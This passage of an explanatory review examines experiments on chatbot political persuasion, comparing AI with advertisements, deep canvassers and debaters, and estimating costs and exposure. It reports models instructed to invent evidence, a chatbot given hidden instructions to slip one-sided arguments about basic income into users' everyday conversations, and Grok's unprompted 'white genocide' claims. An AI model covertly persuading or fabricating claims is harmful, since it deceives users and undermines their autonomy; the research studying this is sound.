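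The minimum wage comparison went wrong because an advertisement against raising the wage to $15 an hour appeared as a blank page. The researchers moved the people who had seen the blank page into the placebo group and used an estimate for the same kind of advertisement from their earlier study. The chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 points for the earlier estimate, adjusted for differences between the two samples.

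In November the researchers tested four models, three of them new, and assigned each participant to a chatbot that disagreed with them. This experiment had no advertisement, so only four of the seven models tested across the two experiments were compared with an advertisement within the same experiment, and only on immigration.

| Model, November 2025 | Average effect | Smallest and largest effect |
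|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 7.1 to 31.4 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 9.1 to 22.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 5.2 to 25.2 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 4.9 to 19.1 |

*Percentage points. The last column covers the two issues and the two directions of persuasion.*

The issue and the side argued mattered more than the choice of model. All four models had their largest effect when they argued for in-state tuition and their smallest when they argued against it. A test of one side of one issue could therefore make the same chatbot look very persuasive or fairly weak.

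Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling chatbots to use facts. In the November experiment, this instruction reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They suggest that the benefit depends on the model, but their prompts may also have contributed. They copied the facts prompt from the British experiments but compared it with their own plain prompt, which asked for concise replies and did not tell the chatbot to hide its purpose. In one published conversation, the chatbot introduced itself as an AI designed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues kept those parts of the prompt the same for every strategy, so theirs is the cleaner test of whether facts help.

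### What these designs do well

Randomization is easier in a chatbot study than in a canvassing study. A computer assigns people who are already taking the survey, so no canvasser can try harder with one group. Nearly everyone assigned to a conversation has one. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, at most about 2 percent of any chatbot group failed to answer the final question, compared with 0.25 percent of the placebo group. This difference could change the estimates by about 2 points at most, far less than the measured effects.

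The samples are also much larger. Canvassers in Miami spoke with 501 people across both groups, while Chen and colleagues assigned about 8,000 people to chatbots in one experiment. Their estimate of the average effect on views about immigration had a standard error of only 0.9 percentage points. With this many people, researchers can compare models and prompts as well as test whether persuasion works.

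Chatbots also follow instructions more consistently than volunteers do. In the November experiment, Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in which a chatbot refused to persuade and discussed both sides instead. Researchers can randomly vary one part of the instructions and keep the rest the same. Canvassing researchers needed several more experiments to separate the effects of the different parts of the Miami conversation.

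Transcripts let researchers study what the chatbot wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to identify 466,769 factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations and check them against online sources. On a sample of 198 messages, the AI's accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 percent of claims as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

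The researchers then tested whether false claims made the chatbots persuasive. They told one model to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that the chatbots' errors were a side effect of producing so many claims.

Researchers can learn less about causes from transcripts when they haven't randomized what the chatbot does. Chen and colleagues found that people changed their minds more in conversations where the chatbot urged them to act, such as by contacting a representative. But in one of their published examples, the chatbot did this only after remarking that it and the participant now agreed. Calls to action may often result from persuasion rather than cause it, and the researchers warn against treating their correlations as causal.

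The records aren't always complete, either. A technical fault meant that Chen and colleagues lost all the GPT conversations from their first experiment.

### When a comparison with advertisements is fair

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* says in its abstract that its effects are larger than those typical of video advertisements. The advertising figures come from earlier experiments with different people in different settings. Those experiments usually compare people who see an advertisement with people who don't, so their results should be compared with the effect of one chatbot (A or B), not the combined effect (A + B).

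The minimum wage result shows how much an estimate taken from an earlier study can depend on who took part. The advertisement's original effect was 9.7 points. Chen and colleagues recruited both samples from Prolific and used nearly the same survey, but the participants differed in age, politics and other ways. Reweighting the earlier sample to match the later one lowered the estimate to 5.9 points. Reweighting normally makes an estimate less precise, yet the reported standard error fell by half, so the adjusted estimate deserves some caution. The chatbots' effect was larger than both the original and adjusted estimates.

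In a fair comparison, researchers randomly assign people from the same pool to a chatbot, an advertisement or a placebo, and ask everyone the same question at the same time. The immigration experiment did this, so it is good evidence that a conversation with one of its chatbots changed more minds than one viewing of its advertisement.

This result doesn't show that chatbots are the better tool for a campaign. The advertisement lasted 43 seconds, while the conversation could last nearly 12 times as long. Campaigns also show advertisements repeatedly, and a different advertisement might have worked better. Above all, an advertisement can reach people who never chose to watch it, whereas a chatbot needs someone willing to talk. A campaign would have to compare the effects per person targeted or per dollar, which the experiment didn't measure.

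### What the experiments estimate

These experiments estimate the average effect of an assigned conversation on members of a paid panel who agreed to take part, measured a few minutes after the conversation ends. Because nearly everyone assigned a conversation has it, the 9.4-point British result should be compared with canvassing estimates for people who answered the door (the CACE), not for everyone on the list (the ITT).

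The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Control participants who chatted about cats or watched an unrelated video did not spend several minutes thinking about the political issue. If thinking and writing about the issue changes people's minds, that change counts as part of the chatbot's effect.

Panel members may respond differently from other people. When Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their sample to match the British population on age, sex and education, the results barely changed. But as with canvassing samples, this weighting doesn't adjust for other traits, such as willingness to type out political opinions or trust an AI model. The researchers argue that comparisons between models or prompts should carry over to other groups better than exact effect sizes. This is reasonable, since a trait that makes people easier to persuade would probably raise the results for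 most chatbots.

Participants in the British experiments could have stopped after two turns for the same pay, but they continued for seven on average, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. However, they had already agreed to a paid study and were sitting in front of the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many people would have such long political conversations outside a survey.

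## Chatbots compared with human canvassers

Most AI persuasion experiments compare a chatbot with an unrelated conversation, an advertisement or another chatbot. A campaign considering replacing its canvassers needs a comparison with human canvassers. Some researchers have tested whether the canvasser's method still works when a chatbot uses it, and others have randomly assigned people to talk with either a chatbot or a human expert.

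### Deep canvassing without a canvasser

*Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment with 1,108 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a deep canvassing conversation with an AI model about undocumented immigration, or to a conversation with the same structure about smartphone preferences.

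The control group chatted about smartphones, so both groups typed answers to an AI model and had similar reasons to get bored and quit. Any later difference between the groups should therefore come from the discussion of immigration. No group received only arguments, so the design can't show whether deep canvassing worked better than plain arguments would have.

Right after the conversation, prejudice was 0.12 standard deviations lower in the immigration group, and support for pro-immigration policies was 0.14 higher. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, gave almost the same results for 1,111 people. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, the immigration group still scored 2.56 points lower on a 0-to-100 prejudice scale (p = 0.005). That p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 4.3 points. The abstract does not mention a five-week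 effect on policy views.

If scores on the prejudice scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the remaining effect is about 0.10 standard deviations. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers' stories about immigrants had an average effect of 0.08, measured over several months. The effects are similar enough to suggest that the method can work without a canvasser, but they were measured with different people and questions, in different years.

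Costello and colleagues also used AI to analyze the transcripts. Attitudes changed most in conversations where the chatbot asked about the person's experience with immigration, the person said they had none, and the chatbot then told a story about a particular immigrant. Exchanges of information alone did not predict change. This fits the doorstep evidence that hearing another person's story matters most. But the researchers didn't randomize what happened within the conversations, and people who admit they lack experience may be more willing to change their minds anyway.

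In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), the instructions for a chatbot arguing about transgender people's access to restrooms include the line "I have a friend named Jamie who is transgender." A canvasser could say that truthfully, but a chatbot can't. Researchers who compare the two have to decide whether to let the chatbot invent friends or have it tell stories about other people.

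### Dropout in two studies of transgender rights

Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*. They adapted the scripts that transgender people's allies used in the Miami experiment. Their software detected the topics in a person's messages and replied with prewritten information and other people's experiences. The software was closer to an automated script than to a current chatbot, so the researchers knew in advance every message it could send.

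*Response Adaptive Experiments*, the University of Chicago's description of the project, reports that the study ran on Facebook Messenger in spring 2023 and collected over 5,000 survey responses. The number of people who responded may be smaller. The description also reports that the conversations could change attitudes even when people knew they were talking with a chatbot.

The published article is more cautious. The estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and reweighted the sample. But dropout differed substantially between the groups, so the researchers also calculated the smallest and largest effects compatible with the missing answers, and that range included zero. The comparison with Miami is also indirect, because the in-person result came from an earlier experiment with different people.

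In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o for about six exchanges or to have no conversation. The chatbot fitted its arguments to each person's moral values, as measured by an earlier questionnaire. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but the gains had shrunk substantially a week later.

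In the chatbot group, 12.2 percent of people dropped out before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. Crabtree and colleagues deliberately left out a placebo conversation because they wanted to compare the chatbot with doing nothing. One drawback was that only the treatment group had a long task to abandon.

Suppose that everyone who finished the chatbot conversation would also have finished the survey without it. Then about 11 percent of the people who answered in the control group would have quit if they had been in the other group:

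(98.5 − 87.8) ÷ 98.5 = 0.109

Nobody knows which people these are. The comparison overstates the chatbot's effect the most if they are the people least sympathetic to transgender rights, because they are then missing from the treatment group while people like them still lower the control group's average. To find the lower bound on the effect, a researcher removes the least sympathetic 11 percent of the control group and compares the groups again. If answers follow a bell curve, this raises the control average by about 0.21 standard deviations, which would cancel all but the largest of the measured effects. Removing the most sympathetic 11 percent instead gives the upper bound.

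Such an extreme pattern of dropout is unlikely. The researchers had asked people about transgender rights beforehand, and their results held up under several methods of correcting for dropout. But those methods correct only for what the researchers measured, and it is hard to measure in advance how much a chatbot that argues for transgender rights will irritate someone.

### Canvassers and debaters against AI

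None of these experiments included a human persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Hackenburg also led the British experiments on 707 political positions.

Participants recruited through Prolific chatted by text with a randomly assigned partner, which was a human persuader, an AI model arguing for the same position, or an AI model discussing a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The first three experiments covered ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

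The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters from world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI models still moved people 6.0 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI model that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the model would have written at key moments. After coaching, the debaters were 4.1 points behind. Coaching may have helped, but this round had 43 debaters and the first had 56, so some of the improvement may reflect who took part.

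For the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. They moved people 6.9 points compared with the neutral conversation, and the AI models moved people 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

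This is strong evidence about typed conversations. Only 4 to 5 percent of matched participants in these three experiments gave no final answer. Dropout differed between groups in the first two, but the AI models were still more persuasive even at the lower bound.

### How much the speed of typing mattered

The AI models wrote messages more than five times as long as the debaters' and sent them almost immediately. Over six turns, that comes to about 1,760 words from an AI model and 320 from a debater. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the models down and shortened their messages to test whether speed and length explained the gap.

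| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect relative to unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

Delaying the messages was easy, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day:

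target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of the sample already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If they wanted 51 words and the average was 60 halfway through, the new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

When restricted to human speed and length, the AI models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the restricted or unrestricted version, the restrictions must have caused the drop in persuasion. But they changed speed and length together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Waiting a minute and a half for a short reply might weaken a conversation even if the arguments were just as good. Testing long, slow messages and short, fast ones would separate the two effects.

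Hackenburg and colleagues think the quantity of information is the main explanation. The restrictions cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

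This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't randomize the number of claims. More claims may persuade people directly, make it more likely that someone hears the one argument that suits them, or simply make a case look strong. The data are consistent with all three explanations.

AI did not have the same advantage in formal debates. *This House Debates AI* (2026) describes Oxford-style debates between a language model and human experts, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, but about the same on evidence and convincingness. The models and tasks differ too much between studies to attribute the result to the format, but a lead in private chats may not carry over to other settings.

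### Donations to Save the Children

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and measured how much of it the participant chose to donate to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that earlier research had found effective.

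Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, with a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio, reported in the abstract as more than three to one, is less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

A donation is a better outcome measure than a survey answer because the person gives up money. But participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received, and they could give at most £1. AppcoUK's real donors had given an average of about £36.50 each. Canvassers also had no chance to use one of their main skills, getting a stranger to stop and listen.

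The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations in the donation experiment, the researchers offered participants another £1 and found no detectable effect of either the AI model or the canvassers. They also surveyed 2,782 people from the policy experiments five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

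### What changes at the door

The canvassers in these experiments used text chat instead of meeting people in person, so people could not see or hear them. They had to type, and the chat software slowed them down by blocking copying and pasting and by preventing them from writing while they waited for a reply. The researchers did this to keep out AI-generated text, but campaign workers who text voters can normally paste in prepared answers.

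Speech would remove much of the difference in speed between the human debaters and the AI models. The debaters produced 54 words every 95 seconds, or about 34 a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. A model's 294-word message would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to a stranger for that long without interrupting. If the models won because they could deliver more information, they should lose part of their advantage in a spoken conversation.

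Information may also matter less at the door. In Kalla and Broockman's immigration experiment, arguments without stories had no detectable effect. The British study used experienced fundraisers but did not recruit them for deep canvassing. Even so, in 71 percent of the human conversations analyzed, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts, an approach similar to deep canvassing. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI models outperformed them by 6.0 points. This counts against the idea that the humans lost because they chose the wrong approach, although a personal story may be much less persuasive when typed in 50-word messages.

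There is little direct evidence on how the medium affects persuasion. In Kalla and Broockman's experiments on prejudice against transgender people, the effect was half as large by phone as at the door. This weakly suggests that physical presence helps, but the experiments were not designed to isolate its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found political videos only slightly more persuasive than text. But watching a video differs from facing someone who is waiting for an answer, so that research can't settle the question either.

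A fair test would take one list of voters who have completed a baseline survey and randomly assign them to a human or an AI persuader, and separately to text or voice. Comparing the four groups would show how much of the effect depends on the persuader and how much on the medium. Another group would get a visit from a canvasser, to show what meeting in person adds. Each medium would need its own placebo conversation.

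Chatbots and canvassers should have the same topic, goal and time limit, and voters should have the same amount of information about who is contacting them. Preparation should be comparable too. In the policy experiments, the AI models' instructions drew on earlier tests with tens of thousands of people in the same kind of typed conversation, while the canvassers had learned to canvass in other settings. The final survey should come later and appear unrelated to the conversation.

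A campaign would also want to compare chatbots and canvassers when each works in the way that suits it best, because it has no reason to slow down its chatbot or keep its canvassers off the doorstep. It should compare the effects per person assigned. If a doorstep conversation moves people by 4 points and canvassers reach 28 percent of their list, the effect is about 1.1 points per person assigned. A chatbot that moves people by 10 points per conversation would need to have a conversation with 11 percent of its list to match that, leaving aside the cost of each method.

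## How often persuasive chatbot conversations happen outside a study

Canvassers usually reach 25 to 30 percent of the people on their lists, which they know because they record the doors where nobody answers. Most chatbot experiments have no such record because they pay people to talk with the chatbot. Outside a study, a campaign with a persuasive chatbot first has to get voters to talk with it. A company whose chatbot already has millions of users could work its arguments into their everyday conversations, but few of those conversations offer an opportunity to do so. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is now easier than getting someone's attention.

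### A chatbot with hidden instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a company could change users' political views if it were more discreet.

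The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants used the platform for four weeks before the main experiment and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to the platform and trust it. People who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences.

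In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Chat inside the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against their view of basic income when it saw an opening | Placebo, about autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Placebo, about autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against their view of basic income |

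Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, taxes or automation. The chatbot had hidden instructions to watch for such moments and argue its assigned side in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and otherwise not to raise the subject. It argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519.

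Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. In the final survey, they answered three questions about basic income both before and after the chat. The answers before the chat show the effect of the eight weeks. At that point the overt group had used the same unmodified chatbot as the control group, so the researchers could combine the two as a comparison group. The answers after the chat show the effect of one overt conversation. About 81 percent of each group took the survey, so unequal dropout is not a concern.

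### What eight weeks achieved

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, for all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income at least once to 60 percent of the stealth group. The subject came up this way in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

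| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the three questions (SD units) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| People compared | 2,566 | 1,406 |

*Movement toward the side the chatbot argued, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.*

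One conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of stealth hints. The effect of the hints was also barely distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues had registered a one-tailed test, which gave a p-value of 0.025, so a two-tailed test would give about 0.05. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks included only one of the three questions and detected no effect at any point.

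For the second row of the table, the researchers treated the $1,500 payment as a hypothetical ballot measure and counted neutral answers as votes against it. They chose this analysis after the fact, but it shows the practical difference between the two results, since a 21-point swing would decide almost any referendum and a 1-point swing would matter only in a close one.

### Low exposure explains only part of the gap

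The 0.034 figure is an ITT, which averages in everyone the chatbot never tried to persuade. To estimate the effect on those it did, Velez and colleagues divided by the increase in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. That increase was 51 percentage points among people who took the final survey. It is smaller than the 60 percent exposure rate because some mentions were too hedged to count as an argument, especially when the chatbot was supposed to oppose basic income. The CACE is then:

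0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

If the 51 percent who were exposed had been persuaded as much as people in the overt conversation, the ITT would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, which is five times what the researchers found. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of five arises because people who did encounter the argument were persuaded much less than those in the overt conversation.

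The division assumes that the hidden instructions affected people's views only through conversations that clearly argued the assigned side. If the hedged mentions also persuaded people a little, the true effect of a clear argument would be even smaller than 0.07, which still wouldn't support the simpler explanation.

The effect was probably weak partly because the arguments were short. In a typical stealth conversation, the chatbot spent 54 words on basic income, about a quarter of the 212 it used in the overt chat, and they appeared while the person was trying to get something else done. Many of the arguments also had time to fade before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the CACE was 0.14, twice the overall figure. But these people weren't a random subset, and even 0.14 is well below 0.36.

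Timing also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the stealth chatbot. The researchers measured the overt effect within minutes of the conversation, whereas some of the stealth conversations had taken place weeks before the survey. They had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but canceled it because the first stealth result was so small. An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly such effects fade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a chatbot's effect on views about immigration fell by 43 percent in five weeks, from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale. If the overt effect on basic income faded at the same rate, it would drop to about 0.20 standard deviations, still roughly three times the stealth CACE.

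Secrecy doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In a pilot on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had been secretly instructed either to emphasize the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The pilot wasn't preregistered and concerned a different subject, but it suggests that hidden instructions can work reasonably well when people spend a whole conversation on the topic, which they rarely did with basic income.

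Velez and colleagues also looked for a dose effect. They reran people's earlier conversations with the hidden instructions to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on their views was no larger. This is weak evidence against a dose effect, because the test was too imprecise to detect the difference it was looking for. If each conversation had the same small effect, the top third's views should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third's.

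### How far the result applies

Stealth persuasion was probably easier in this experiment than it would be on most political subjects, because jobs and money come up often and people are less attached to their views on basic income than to their party. On this platform, 1.8 percent of conversations were about economic problems, 0.3 percent were about immigration, and 0.04 percent were about abortion. A company trying to change views on abortion would have far fewer chances to do so, and its users would be harder to persuade.

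The payments also raised exposure, since people having ten conversations a week have more chances to encounter the subject than occasional users do. The changes to the platform raised it further. They applied to all three groups, so they didn't bias the comparison, but they mean that 60 percent is not a natural exposure rate. The one-third who had encountered the subject after five weeks is a better guide, though they were also paid to chat. The researchers estimate that reaching 60 percent without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

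Other parts of the design worked against persuasion. The instructions were restrained, and the researchers had a second AI model check for mentions that sounded forced, so the software could delete some before users saw them. A company could raise the subject more often, argue at greater length or train its model to be more persuasive instead of only adding a paragraph to its instructions. Its users would also have had years to come to trust it, rather than four weeks. Participants knew from the consent process that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

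A more forceful approach would be easier to notice. Even with these restrained instructions, the stealth group was 0.13 standard deviations more likely than the control group to agree that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. They hadn't detectably cut back their use by the end of the eight weeks. These effects are also small, but a company with commercial rivals has reason to worry about them. Velez and colleagues add that hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, so outside auditors could look for it by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions.

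The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a discreet change to a chatbot's instructions has little persuasive effect on one issue over two months. It provides much less evidence about what would happen if a company were willing to be blunt, or if a chatbot slanted its answers slightly on many issues for several years.

### The cost of getting people to talk

A campaign has to pay to start conversations because it doesn't have a chatbot that millions of people use every day. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* treats persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and estimates the cost of both together.

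For the second step, Chen, Kalla and their co-authors ran an experiment with 5,198 people in December 2024. A chatbot conversation and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. The increase was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later.

For the first step, they tried three ways of recruiting people to talk with a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, then bought others that offered $1, and finally used Prolific. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. That contact rate, 0.9 percent, is about one-thirtieth of a canvasser's.

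| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect. For unpaid Meta users, for example, $3.68 ÷ 0.05 is about $74. The researchers call this the cost of a vote, although they measured agreement with a tuition policy. Canvassing experiments show how much harder it is to change someone's choice of candidate.

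The chatbot's apparent advantage depends heavily on the assumed effects. The video also moved people 5 points in the survey, but the researchers assumed that it would keep only 1 percent of that effect in real life, when viewers are free to ignore it, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1 percent figure was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates for the video, which ranged up to 60 percent, with a median of 14.

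It's easy to see how much this matters. If s is the share of its survey effect that the video keeps, the cost per person persuaded is:

$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × s) = $1 ÷ s

If the video keeps 1 percent of its effect, its cost is $100, and at the experts' median of 14 percent it is about $7. The chatbot is cheaper only if the video keeps less than about 2 percent of its effect. These estimates use the researchers' advertising price of $50 per thousand views, which campaign professionals had paid in the 2024 election. Google's own figures were between $2.70 and $8.10, which would lower the video's cost to between $5 and $16 even if it kept only 1 percent of its effect.

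The researchers deliberately chose assumptions unfavorable to the video, so the result is best read as a limit on how cheap chatbots might be by comparison. Newer chatbots would do somewhat better, since in Chen and colleagues' later experiment on the same issue, the chatbots' effect was about 50 percent larger than an advertisement's. With that advantage, the chatbot would be cheaper if the video kept less than about 3 percent of its effect, still far below the experts' median.

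The assumption that a chatbot would be just as persuasive outside the study is also doubtful. The researchers noticed that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than people on Prolific, where the 5-point estimate came from. If a conversation with a Meta user is half as persuasive, the cost per person persuaded doubles.

Chatbots may compare better with canvassers than with advertisements. At $3 per attempted visit and an effect of 1.1 percentage points across everyone on the list, canvassing costs about $270 per person persuaded. A chatbot would cost less per person persuaded even if its effect were only a third of that measured in surveys. This rough calculation combines different studies, but it suggests that a campaign could save money by replacing some canvassing with chatbots, and that spending the money on advertisements would be better still.

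Recruiting enough people is a separate problem. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5 percent of them would mean persuading 5,500 people. The researchers estimate that showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults on Meta would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. They say this may be too high because people respond more readily to a university than to other organizations.

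### Voters who ask, and campaigns that text

Some voters now bring up politics with chatbots themselves, although these estimates are based on the assumption that someone has to push it into the conversation. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots to check viral claims or to research minor races with little news coverage.

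Persuasive conversations are still a small part of what people do with chatbots. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 involved elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues in general accounted for 5.75 percent.

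People have so many chatbot conversations that counting political ones as a share of the total can make them look rarer than they are. On Velez and colleagues' platform, only 0.74 percent of conversations concerned the midterms, but that came to 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people in eight weeks, or nearly one for every two people. A few people may have had most of them. The closest equivalent to a canvasser's contact rate would be the share of voters who have at least one such conversation before an election, which none of these figures measures.

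Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That's plausible for a Senate race but less convincing for the minor races NPR's voters asked about, where even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates. Canvassers have also had more success in races where the ballot has no party labels.

However, a conversation about politics may not be persuasive. ChatGPT told the man in West Virginia that it shouldn't tell him how to vote. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might instead reinforce a person's existing leaning, leaving them more confident but no better informed. An experiment that measures only whether people switch sides would miss that increase in confidence.

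Campaigns are also starting conversations by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of midterm campaigns used AI models to text with voters, mainly to learn what they cared about but sometimes to change their minds. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

The only figures on how many people respond come from companies that sell the service. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026), a partner at one of them, Vector Political, said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. Together, these figures imply that 0.5 to 2 percent of the people contacted have a long conversation. He also said that the company had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 messages.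 That rate is close to the 0.9 percent who talked with the chatbot advertised on Meta. If such a conversation moves people by 10 points, the effect per person contacted is about 0.1 points, less than a tenth of the effect of canvassing. But a text costs far less than a visit, and a campaign can send millions.

Fewer people may reply to a chatbot if they are told it is one. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking with a virtual assistant. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a description of contact from a campaign. The description randomly varied whether the contact would come from a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade. People found contact from AI less acceptable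 and more threatening to their autonomy, and they were more inclined to avoid the campaign afterward. The study did not find a similarly consistent drop in willingness to take part in the conversation. Because people were reacting to a description, the study doesn't show how many would ignore a real message.

A small effect can change the result of a very close election. Suppose a fifth of voters use the same chatbot, and it raises their support for a ballot measure by 1 percentage point. The yes vote rises by 0.2 points and the margin by 0.4. A campaign that openly used a chatbot to talk with 1 percent of voters and moved them 21 points would gain about the same amount.

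Both examples assume generous effects. The 1-point estimate could easily be zero, and the 21-point effect was measured minutes after a conversation about an unfamiliar policy. The chatbot in that experiment also argued against each person's own view, whereas a company trying to win a vote would push everyone in one direction, including people who already agreed. Low exposure therefore makes it unlikely that chatbots would cause a landslide, but it doesn't rule out their changing the outcome of a close vote.

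### Experimenting on people who haven't agreed

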